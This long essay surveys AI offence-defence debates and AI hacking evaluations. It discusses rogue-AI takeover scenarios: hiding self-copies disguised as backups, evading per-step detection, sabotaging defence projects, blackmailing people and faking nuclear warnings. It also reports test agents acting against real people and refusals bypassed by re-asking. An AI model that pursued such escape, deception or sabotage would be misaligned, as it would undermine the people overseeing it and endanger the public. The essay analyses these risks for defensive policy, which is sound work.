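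Their best historical evidence comes from software testing. For years, automated tools such as *fuzzers*, which feed a program unexpected inputs until it fails, have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, including criminals, but defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing and made the tools a standard part of their work. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's earlier history was rougher. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

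A few months' delay can still matter a great deal, depending on how people use it. In the earlier worked example, six more months of warning halved the exposure window. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run and that testing models before release could give defenders time.

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and held back an OpenAI model because of cyber risks, then lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Lawfare urged officials to use the time before the next such model to hire technical staff, standardise their evaluations and build resilience. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that efforts to keep models from bad actors could divert money and political attention from repairing weak infrastructure. A restriction could then lengthen both the warning time and the time needed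 to build defences, so the exposure window might not shrink.

Resilience also requires more of governments than restriction does. A president can restrict a few companies by order, but protecting thousands of schools, hospitals and power stations takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little of this so far. They think it has to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because later technologies will bring similar problems.

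The argument is about misuse, and only part of it carries over to rogue AI. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill, so screening orders for dangerous materials could obstruct an AI as well as a person. A developer is at most indirectly responsible when a criminal misuses its model, so the objection to burdening AI companies is weaker when the developer has lost control of the model and its own system is causing the harm.

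### What the historical record can show

The essayist Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence-defence balance rarely changes much, even after enormous changes in technology. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but viruses and ransomware still don't threaten a large share of the internet's economic value. Reading a human genome costs about a millionth of what it once did, but biological attacks haven't noticeably increased. The share of people killed in war each year shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords to air strikes.

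Tabarrok suggests that the balance between attack and defence is stable because attackers have to defend themselves too. Hackers need to secure their own computers, and an invading army has to hold the land it takes. A technology that favours attack therefore exposes the attacker as well. He accepts that AI might be different but wants strong evidence before believing it.

Critics reply that these figures don't measure the balance between attack and defence. Deaths in war depend heavily on how much a population will endure before it stops fighting, and losses online depend on what people are willing to put there. Modern encryption gave defenders a huge advantage, which allowed shops and banks to move online. Without it, the internet would be smaller and less valuable, but the losses might still be small compared with its total value.

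A stable average can also hide dangerous periods. The yearly death rate from war has varied by a factor of about a hundred, and strong states have sometimes destroyed weaker ones completely. The conquerors' advantage later faded, but too late to help their victims. A rogue AI might likewise need only one short period of advantage to cause a catastrophe.

The attackers in the record were also human, and they generally wanted the world to be habitable after they won. A government that releases an uncontrollable disease endangers its own population. An AI doesn't breathe or catch diseases, so it could use some weapons without needing to defend itself against them, and Tabarrok's explanation for the stability would no longer apply. This difference matters less while AI needs people to run power stations and repair servers, because killing them would eventually shut down its own computers. Nobody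 knows how long that dependence will last, and a very capable AI might find ways to shorten it.

Another problem with using the past to judge the risk of extinction is that people will never find human extinction in their own history, whether they were safe or just lucky. But survivors could have recorded a war that killed half of humanity, and there has never been one. The record is therefore some evidence that new technology seldom leads to destruction on that scale when humans fight each other, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker that doesn't share human needs.

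### Defensive acceleration

Defenders could also try to shift the balance in their favour. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls for *defensive acceleration*, which means speeding up protective technologies more than those that help attackers. He wants defences that don't depend on good people, or good AIs, being in charge. His examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air and open-source vaccines.

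In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030, mainly with biological weapons. Buterin objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI in this scenario becomes immensely powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters and disease sensors in buildings.

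Buterin guesses that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply and people adopt the measures widely enough, together they would cut the spread by a factor of 18. Patients who would otherwise have each infected 15 others would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would shrink. Buterin still expects an AI-driven biological war to be extremely dangerous. He hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. It might not deter one that expected its developer to replace it soon.

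Buterin argues that such defences work only if the hostile AI doesn't control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, can't hack and disable everyone's defences at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. He also accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, fears that a six-month lead might be enough for a misaligned AI to win. Tom Davidson, who was more optimistic, replied in the same discussion that physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, so a six-month lead should matter less. Whether six months is enough probably depends on the attack. An AI that had to build factories could lose its lead before it finished them, while one that only needed to break into computers might need less time.

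### Will good AI outmatch rogue AI?

One argument is that defenders could have far more AI working for them than a rogue system would. An escaped AI would probably start with whatever computers it could steal or rent, while companies and governments would have large data centres and many copies of the best models.

That is only true if the other systems stay loyal. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that even AIs no more capable than humans could come to outnumber us and control more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against us. Another participant in the discussion of Buterin's essay pointed out that companies use similar training methods and data, so different companies' models may share the same faults. If the best models were all misaligned, they could cooperate and share the gains. One of them might instead side with humans in return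 for a larger share, but people might have no way to make it keep its promise.

Defenders also have to know whether they can trust their AI. Kokotajlo imagines a misaligned system that runs many impressive defence projects but neglects the ones that would stop it. Davidson suggests asking the AI and a group of human experts for separate lists of the 50 best projects. If the AI left out an excellent idea that the experts listed, its developer would have reason to investigate and could retrain it. Kokotajlo doubts that employees could agree on whether an omission was sabotage or an honest difference of opinion. The test also can't reveal a missing project that none of the experts thought of.

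Making an AI trustworthy takes time and money that a rogue system doesn't have to spend. Kokotajlo expects this work to delay companies by more than three months, which is significant if a six-month lead could be decisive.

The law both restricts and helps defenders. A rogue AI can ignore the law when it breaks into computers, but a security team that traces an attack to somebody else's server generally needs the owner's permission or legal authority to go in, and may need another government's help if the server is abroad. However, defenders who obey the law can inspect their own systems, install patches openly, call the police and ask a data centre to cut the power. Buterin would also use the law to strengthen defences in advance, by making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

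He also prefers protecting potential victims to hunting down attackers, because a powerful AI could turn a centralised surveillance system against the people who built it. Protective measures also don't require anyone to access other people's computers. Kokotajlo replies that such measures aren't always practical. For example, society deals with murder by catching murderers because it can't expect everyone to wear body armour.

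A protective measure can increase danger elsewhere. The Course Correct gives the example of a fictional country that builds walls against one neighbour. Another neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The walls make that less likely, so an attack becomes more attractive. Buterin's air filters seem unlikely to have this effect, but defenders would need to check for it before making a whole country harder to reach.

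None of this helps if powerful AI arrives before the defences. Buterin, a leading advocate of building defences faster, found this the most compelling objection to his original proposal. If liability weren't enough, he would support having a way to slow AI down at a critical moment by cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. For example, manufacturers could design industrial AI chips to stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week.

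### What would have to be true

The optimistic case depends on people noticing and repairing limited harms faster than new damage accumulates, and on their paying for defences against irreversible harms before anyone has seen the disaster. Defence is easier if the attack relies on something AI can't easily replace, such as laboratory equipment or human labour.

Buterin argues that most of these defences are technically possible, or soon will be. Whether anyone will build them in time is less certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, asked in the discussion of Buterin's essay why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. His example suggests that people can neglect a useful defence even when it requires no new factories or international agreements.

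Adaptation also depends heavily on whether defenders can trust the AI they use. If that AI is misaligned, several layers of defence could fail together. The case for adaptation is strongest where people can check a defence themselves, as they can with an air filter or a rule that a person must approve every order for dangerous materials. It is weakest against attacks so fast that people have to leave the whole response to AI.

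## Which actions might be over before a response can work?

Many harmful actions happen too fast for anyone to interrupt, but far fewer of them also cause harm that can't be repaired. A thief with a stolen card number can buy a television in seconds, before the cardholder notices. The bank then cancels the card and refunds the money, so the theft does little lasting harm.

Four tests help to pick out the actions that a response might not stop:

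1. The action becomes irreversible in less than the defenders' response time.
2. The warning signs are weak, or look like something harmless.
3. One success does so much harm that people can't simply learn from it and do better next time.
4. The defence has to be in place already, because little that people improvise afterwards will help.

A slow action can still meet the first test if the warning signs are weak. Suppose an AI needs 24 months to make its position irreversible, and governments need 6 months to agree on a response and carry it out. They would finish 6 months early if somebody noticed after 12 months, but 2 months too late if nobody noticed for 20 months.

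The table applies the tests to four things a rogue AI might do. The entries are rough judgements.

| Action | Time until irreversible | Warning signs | Harm from one success | Must the defence be ready beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a pandemic | Days or weeks until containment fails, though people can slow the spread for months afterwards | Weak at first, because early cases can look like ordinary illness | Very large | Mostly |
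| Interfering with nuclear decisions | Minutes, once leaders believe an attack is under way | Ambiguous, because a false alarm can look real | Very large | Almost entirely |
| Attacking many kinds of infrastructure at once | Seconds or hours for the failures, days or weeks until shortages kill many people | Weak before the attack, obvious afterwards | Large, but repairs usually limit it | Partly |
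| Secretly gathering money, access and influence | Months or years | Many small signs, each with an innocent explanation | Ranges from fraud to permanent loss of control | Partly, because people can still act until late in the process |

### Nuclear decisions

Interference with nuclear decisions comes closest to meeting all four tests. A missile launched from another continent arrives in about half an hour, so leaders who want to retaliate before it lands have only minutes to decide. Nobody can call a missile back after launch. A rogue AI might not need to control any weapons if it could persuade leaders that they were under attack.

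In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. An AI that understood what officers look for might produce a more convincing false alarm.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a report on AI and global security, warns that military AI systems may recommend actions faster than operators can examine them. Operators may also give those recommendations too much weight because they seem objective. Few if any past cases exist of AI supporting nuclear decisions, so developers have little to test such systems against. Rival governments also cannot easily verify each other's promises that humans will always make the decision.

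The best defence may be to give leaders less reason to hurry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), says that by the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had a reasonably secure *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate even after a surprise attack. Submarines mattered most to this capability, because an attacker had almost no chance of finding them all. A leader whose submarines will survive can wait to see whether a warning is real. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis.

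A submarine fleet takes far longer than half an hour to build, so this defence has to exist beforehand. It could also become obsolete. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, which would give each side a reason to strike first. If AI provided that technology, it would make nuclear war more likely without interfering with any launch system.

### Attacks on infrastructure

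In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations, switched the equipment back on by hand and restored the supply within hours.

Infrastructure failures are often recoverable for similar reasons. An attack on control software usually leaves most of the machinery intact, so workers can run it by hand or reload the software from a clean copy. Hospitals have generators, homes have some food, and neighbouring regions can send engineers. The failure may take only seconds, but most of the deaths would come later, from cold, thirst or lack of medical care, so restoring services quickly can prevent many of them.

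Simultaneous attacks could remove some of these advantages. Repair crews need fuel and telephones, which in turn need electricity, and a neighbouring region with its own blackout has no engineers to spare. The Federation of American Scientists describes a related problem in *tightly coupled* systems, where a failure in one part spreads quickly to others and leaves people little time to intervene. Recovery is also much slower if the attack destroys large equipment that is built to order. An AI that still had access could attack again during the repairs, so engineers might have to run services without the affected computers until they had removed the AI.

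*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes a "blitz" in which an AI attacks existing systems during or soon after its development. The AI would aim to cause enough chaos to survive and gather resources, perhaps by paying or blackmailing people to work for it. If the attack caused a national blackout, that would be only the start of the AI's plan. But a long blackout could also shut down the AI itself, unless it had secured another power supply.

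### Gathering power in secret

An AI could instead avoid doing anything alarming until attempts to stop it would probably fail. In the meantime, it might earn or steal money, obtain passwords, copy itself to more computers and make itself useful to influential people. Companies and governments would come to depend on it.

Such a plan has many steps, and somebody could notice any of them. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* illustrates this with LogiCore-7, an invented logistics AI that passes its developer's safety tests, then hides copies of itself in other systems and describes them as backups. An outside security team notices unusual traffic between its servers and some warehouse machinery, while separate monitoring shows that it is using more computing power than its job requires. Neither sign proves much alone, but with both in hand, people decide to isolate the system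 before it can do serious damage.

If a plan has ten steps and each has an independent 10% chance of being detected, the chance that somebody notices at least one is about 65%. If the AI is skilled enough to cut the chance at each step to 1%, the overall chance falls to about 10%. The chances may also not be independent, because a disguise that fools one monitor may fool them all.

Somebody also has to recognise what the sign means and have the authority to act on it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out that a police force can generally act only after somebody breaks the law, so it might be unable to stop an AI that gained power legally. It also argues that many layers of defence don't help if there is one short route around them. Defenders facing an AI that could seize control in three steps would have few of the chances to stop it that they had with LogiCore-7.

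### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks people have avoided drawing a black one more through luck than care.

In his main thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. A few people in any large population would want to, so cities would soon start to be destroyed. Governments couldn't keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass and metal. In reality a bomb requires material that is very hard to make, but physicists didn't choose this and couldn't have changed it.

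Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis assumes that states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, that countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and that people's motives vary widely. He calls the few who would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal by it the *apocalyptic residual*.

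An action can be dangerous because it is very easy or because a single success is so destructive. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could make one crude nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions from one release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. If 100 independent attempts each had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded, which might mean losing a city if the weapon were the bomb, or civilisation if it were the disease.

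Vulnerabilities can also end. The vulnerability to nuclear weapons would end once people had an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, and people never lose the knowledge of how to make the weapons, the vulnerability never ends. For a few dangers, then, starting work on defences earlier wouldn't help, because there is no countermeasure to build.

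Bostrom concludes that protecting the world from every possible black ball would require much stronger global government and very extensive surveillance, in some cases before the invention appears. He acknowledges that narrower measures, such as closer control of some laboratory equipment, would give partial protection. Such extensive surveillance would carry its own dangers, including Buterin's worry that a powerful AI could turn it against the people who built it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is pushing the world towards anything like easy nuclear weapons, and warned against relying too much on governance.

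Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument is mostly about human attackers. A rogue AI could join what he calls the apocalyptic residual, the actors who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, and it might be far more capable than the others. But the hypothesis doesn't show that any particular AI would want to destroy civilisation, or that any technology it could reach is a "black ball", one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

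People who prepare for an irreversible action in advance have to rely on calculations of the danger, and even careful experts can underestimate it. Before Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated that the explosion would be equivalent to 6 million tonnes of TNT, and certainly no more than 8 million. They had wrongly assumed that one ingredient wouldn't contribute, and the explosion was equivalent to 15 million tonnes.

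### Why well-behaved AIs might not protect us

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios well-behaved AIs would fail to defend against rogue ones. An *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do.

He gives four reasons. Attack may be easier than defence. People may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act. The good AGIs may lack resources. And a successful defence may require stopping anyone from building dangerous AGIs at all, which is much more aggressive than guarding a network.

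Distrust of defensive AI also slows the response. If an AI recommends disconnecting a thousand of a power company's computers, a manager may sensibly check the advice first, because following bad advice could itself cause a blackout, but the response may then come too late.

A rogue AI is free to break the law. It also doesn't have to get people with different interests to agree, as Max Ra notes in a comment on another of Byrnes's essays.

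Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global cooperation or social resilience would solve these problems. He sees three drastic alternatives. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building an AGI. They could use a friendly AGI that isn't *corrigible*, meaning it wouldn't let people correct it or switch it off. Or they could build a massive defence after an AGI had caused a catastrophe, if enough people survived it. He thinks all three are unlikely, partly because responsible people would hesitate to use an AGI so aggressively.

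In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd fears that once many groups have AGIs that can improve themselves, whoever attacks first will probably win. The attacker would hide while its AI rapidly became more intelligent and better at attacking. This could happen even if every AGI obeyed its owner, because one vicious owner might be enough.

The strongest reply is that people can settle some of these questions beforehand. A hospital can decide today which computers a defensive AI may disconnect without asking, and practise working without them. People then have to trust the AI only with a limited, reversible action. Having to hide may also slow a rogue AI down. If it needs large data centres to improve itself, it has to conceal its use of electricity and chips, and it will improve more slowly if it can use only a little at a time. Neither reply helps much if a small, hidden system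 can become decisively stronger within days.

### Would more time help against a superintelligence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that ordinary preparation would not save a world facing a *superintelligence*, an AI much more capable than people at every kind of thinking. They make this case in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, which discusses a fictional disaster caused by an AI called Sable.

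They accept that extra time matters if people use it to change course, but they doubt that people could use it to make the world safe with a hostile superintelligence in it. Even if American companies refused suspicious orders for synthetic DNA, a laboratory abroad might accept them for a high enough price, and a clever AI might get past the checks. Today's AI could repair many superficial flaws in the internet, but they think an AI able to repair it so well that a superintelligence could find no gap would almost certainly be dangerous too.

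They think even perfect protection of DNA laboratories and computer networks wouldn't be enough, because a superintelligence could do harm through any channel that lets it do good. If people blocked the obvious routes, it might start a religion, buy robots to build its own laboratory, or find a method nobody had thought of. They conclude that the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it. MIRI, the research institute where both men work, says its research leadership would put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene aggressively in the near term.

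The best reply is that defenders don't have to close every route to gain something. If an AI can't order what it needs and has to build its own laboratory, it must find a site, buy equipment and get everything working, which gives people more time and more chances to notice. An AI that started a religion would also need time to attract followers. Closing the fastest and quietest routes could leave the AI with slower, more visible ones. Physical limits on machinery and materials would still apply however clever it was.

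Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the remaining route might be fast, invisible and unknown to people. No list of precautions can rule this out. But it is hard to know how much weight to give an attack that nobody can describe, since the same reasoning would make almost any defence look inadequate. The claim is most plausible if an AI has an enormous advantage over people, and it applies much less to an AI that is somewhat better than the best human hackers but ordinary at planning or persuasion.

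### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction using means people already know about. Michael Vermeer, the first author, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try.

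They concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The war would kill an appalling number of people, but some would survive and might rebuild the population.

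The team found disease harder to dismiss because it judged that engineered pathogens could probably kill almost everyone they infected. The main obstacle would be reaching communities that cut themselves off once they understood the danger. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species.

An AI that tried to cause human extinction through global warming would be unlikely to finish before people could respond. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't be enough, because people could move to cooler places, even to the poles. A few hundred million tonnes of far more powerful greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, but making that much would take a large industry, which people, including international monitors, would have many chances to notice and shut down.

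To succeed by any of these routes, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because the first attack would probably leave survivors, and it would have to hunt them down after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed. The team thought extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and wouldn't happen by accident. But they couldn't rule out the disease and climate routes, and they thought it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

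Vermeer opposes halting AI development over this uncertain danger. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving disease monitoring. These measures would also protect people from threats unrelated to AI.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that RAND gave no reason why a more intelligent attacker would limit itself to these three routes. It also argues that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone directly, because conquerors usually take over by showing that further resistance is hopeless. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in May 1940 after a German bombing raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants.

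The comparison shows that killing people is different from controlling them, but it probably makes control look too easy. German troops were already in the Netherlands and could occupy it after the surrender. Britain endured much heavier bombing without surrendering, partly because no army had landed. A rogue AI would need some equivalent of an occupying army, such as robots, human supporters or control of things people couldn't live without.

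One reader complained that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. The reply was that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any means and with no deadline. This is a good reason not to treat RAND's result as a measure of the overall danger from AI, but it doesn't show that RAND was wrong about how hard it would be to kill everyone while people could still resist.

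### Mass death, loss of control and extinction

A single fast attack may be enough to kill a large part of humanity. A nuclear exchange could kill most of its victims before anyone could stop it, and a pandemic could spread too far to contain. Survivors could still rebuild and learn from the attack, which might give civilisation a second chance to improve its defences.

Permanent loss of control could involve far fewer deaths, or none at first. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, lists an irreversible loss of human control separately from large-scale social harm and malicious use. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026) expects that people could lose control either quickly, to a rogue AI, or more gradually. In both cases, a response would have to come while people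 could still shut the systems down or replace them. They might not recognise their last chance to do so until it had passed, because ordinary life could continue for years.

Extinction is the least likely of the three to be over before anyone can respond. RAND's routes to extinction all require either a long build-up or a long pursuit of survivors. That time is of little use if people have already lost control. So even if sceptics are right that no sudden attack would kill everyone, people could fairly quickly lose the ability to prevent extinction.

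### How capable would the AI have to be?

The Federation of American Scientists divides opinion about AI's future into three camps. The first thinks AI's powers are largely illusory, the second expects a powerful but manageable technology, and the third expects systems that become far more powerful than humans and escape their control. These expectations matter more for some of the four actions than for others.

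Nuclear interference depends least on superintelligence. Leaders have only minutes to judge a warning, and a moderately capable AI, or even an ordinary software fault, could mislead them. Causing a blackout doesn't require superhuman ability either, but keeping the power off while thousands of engineers try to restore it is much harder. The need for materials and practical laboratory work limits a weaker AI trying to start a pandemic, but a stronger one might get around those limits.

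Secretly gathering enough power to take over depends most on a large advantage over people. In the ten-step example, an AI would probably fail if people had a 10% chance of catching it at each step, and would probably succeed if they had a 1% chance.

Herd, in a comment on *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, regards most of the proposed defences as a stopgap. He thinks they could work against roughly human-level AI and add months or years of safety, but wouldn't hold against a system that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level. On that view, it is still valuable for a country to secure its power stations and keep AI away from nuclear warnings, provided that people use the extra time to decide whether to build the stronger system at all.

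## How much time have defenders had in cybersecurity?

People who defend computer networks repeat the defence process constantly, and they record when a software maker released a patch, how long owners took to install it and, in many cases, when attackers first used the flaw. These records make cybersecurity the best-measured test of whether defences arrive in time. It is also a fairly easy test for defenders, because a software maker can copy a patch to millions of computers at almost no cost.

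### From flaw to patch

Most flaws begin as a programmer's mistake that nobody notices. A researcher who finds one usually tells the software's maker privately, who then writes, tests and releases a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch, which can mean checking that it won't break other programs and restarting machines that people are using.

Attackers who find a software flaw first can use it as a zero-day, before any patch exists. After the patch comes out, they can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what was fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Turning a flaw into a working attack used to take skilled people about three weeks on average, according to 2017 research that Murphy and Stone cite.

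Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that, for flaws that attackers exploit, the average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative number means attacks began before the patch was available, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* says is now routine. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can lower this average considerably. The average also excludes flaws that nobody attacked, so installing patches promptly is still worthwhile.

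Organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers already use. The telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with such flaws in 2025, using a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws, down from 38%.

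Defenders' workload had also grown. The median organisation had 11 of these flaws to fix in the earlier year and roughly 50% more in 2025, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Multiplying each year's number by the share fixed gives about four repairs in each year. This estimate is rough because it applies an overall percentage to a median organisation, but it suggests that defenders fixed about as many flaws as before. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Verizon compared the situation to a treadmill picking up speed. AI probably didn't cause the increase, because Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that Verizon's data come from before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

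Defenders have made more progress at noticing intruders. The median time intruders spent inside a network before anyone found them fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 days in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Most of that improvement is several years old, though, and the median has recently risen, from 10 days in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. In about a third of cases, the victims learned of the break-in from someone outside the organisation.

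### How quickly AI is getting better at hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks. It then uses these estimates to find the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, these were tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes.

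In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. At the slower rate, tasks get nearly three times longer in a year, and at the faster rate nearly six times. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

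The estimate has weaknesses. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few humans have been timed on those six. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so they are too easy to measure its limit. AISI also restricts how much text a model can process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. But the pre-Mythos estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and data on ordinary software tasks from the testing organisation METR give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

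Hacking a company takes more than solving separate puzzles, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 and also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had completed before. Defenders who had prepared for the April version would have faced a stronger attacker a month later, even though no new product had launched.

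The Last Ones has a deliberately planted attack route and no defenders. AISI therefore spent five months designing, building and securing a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger controls and no planted route. "It was solved the first time we used it", the Institute said, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

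Zero Energy also had no person or AI responding to alarms, though its computers had automated protection. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and a wrongly configured router let the models skip the outer defences. The network was also small and, unlike most real companies, didn't use cloud services. But AISI regards the models' results as a minimum, and bigger budgets or a human guide might have improved them.

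In a typical run, GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The median intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days, long enough for an attacker working at that speed to finish more than 20 such attacks one after another. A real attack might set off alarms much sooner, and it isn't clear that models are getting better at evading detection. The security company Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of its tests of evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-6 Astra was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

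Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He cautions that the test, which used a simulated network, provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

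Government testers have also had trouble keeping up. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. Most of its testing could resume only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Defenders who rely on government tests for warning lose time whenever a test takes months to build or has to stop.

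### How long until everyone has it?

Developers can ban criminals from their closed models, but they can't recall an open-weight model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it. The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones is therefore a good measure of the adaptation buffer against human attackers.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model at the time was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on standalone hacking tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, on simulated networks. AISI has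 less confidence in the network comparison because it has few networks to test on.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek didn't get as far through the attack, but someone with a fixed budget could make about 70 times as many attempts. It occasionally refused, and AISI got around this by asking again.

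Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts in July, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the Institute wrote with its American counterpart, still placed it well behind the leading models. The two bodies gave it 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 never turned one into full control of the program, while the best closed models did so for 20 on average. The length of the buffer therefore depends on what the attacker needs to do. An occasional success against a weak network may come within three months, but reliable attacks on well-made software may take longer. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach roughly Astra's level of hacking ability during 2027.

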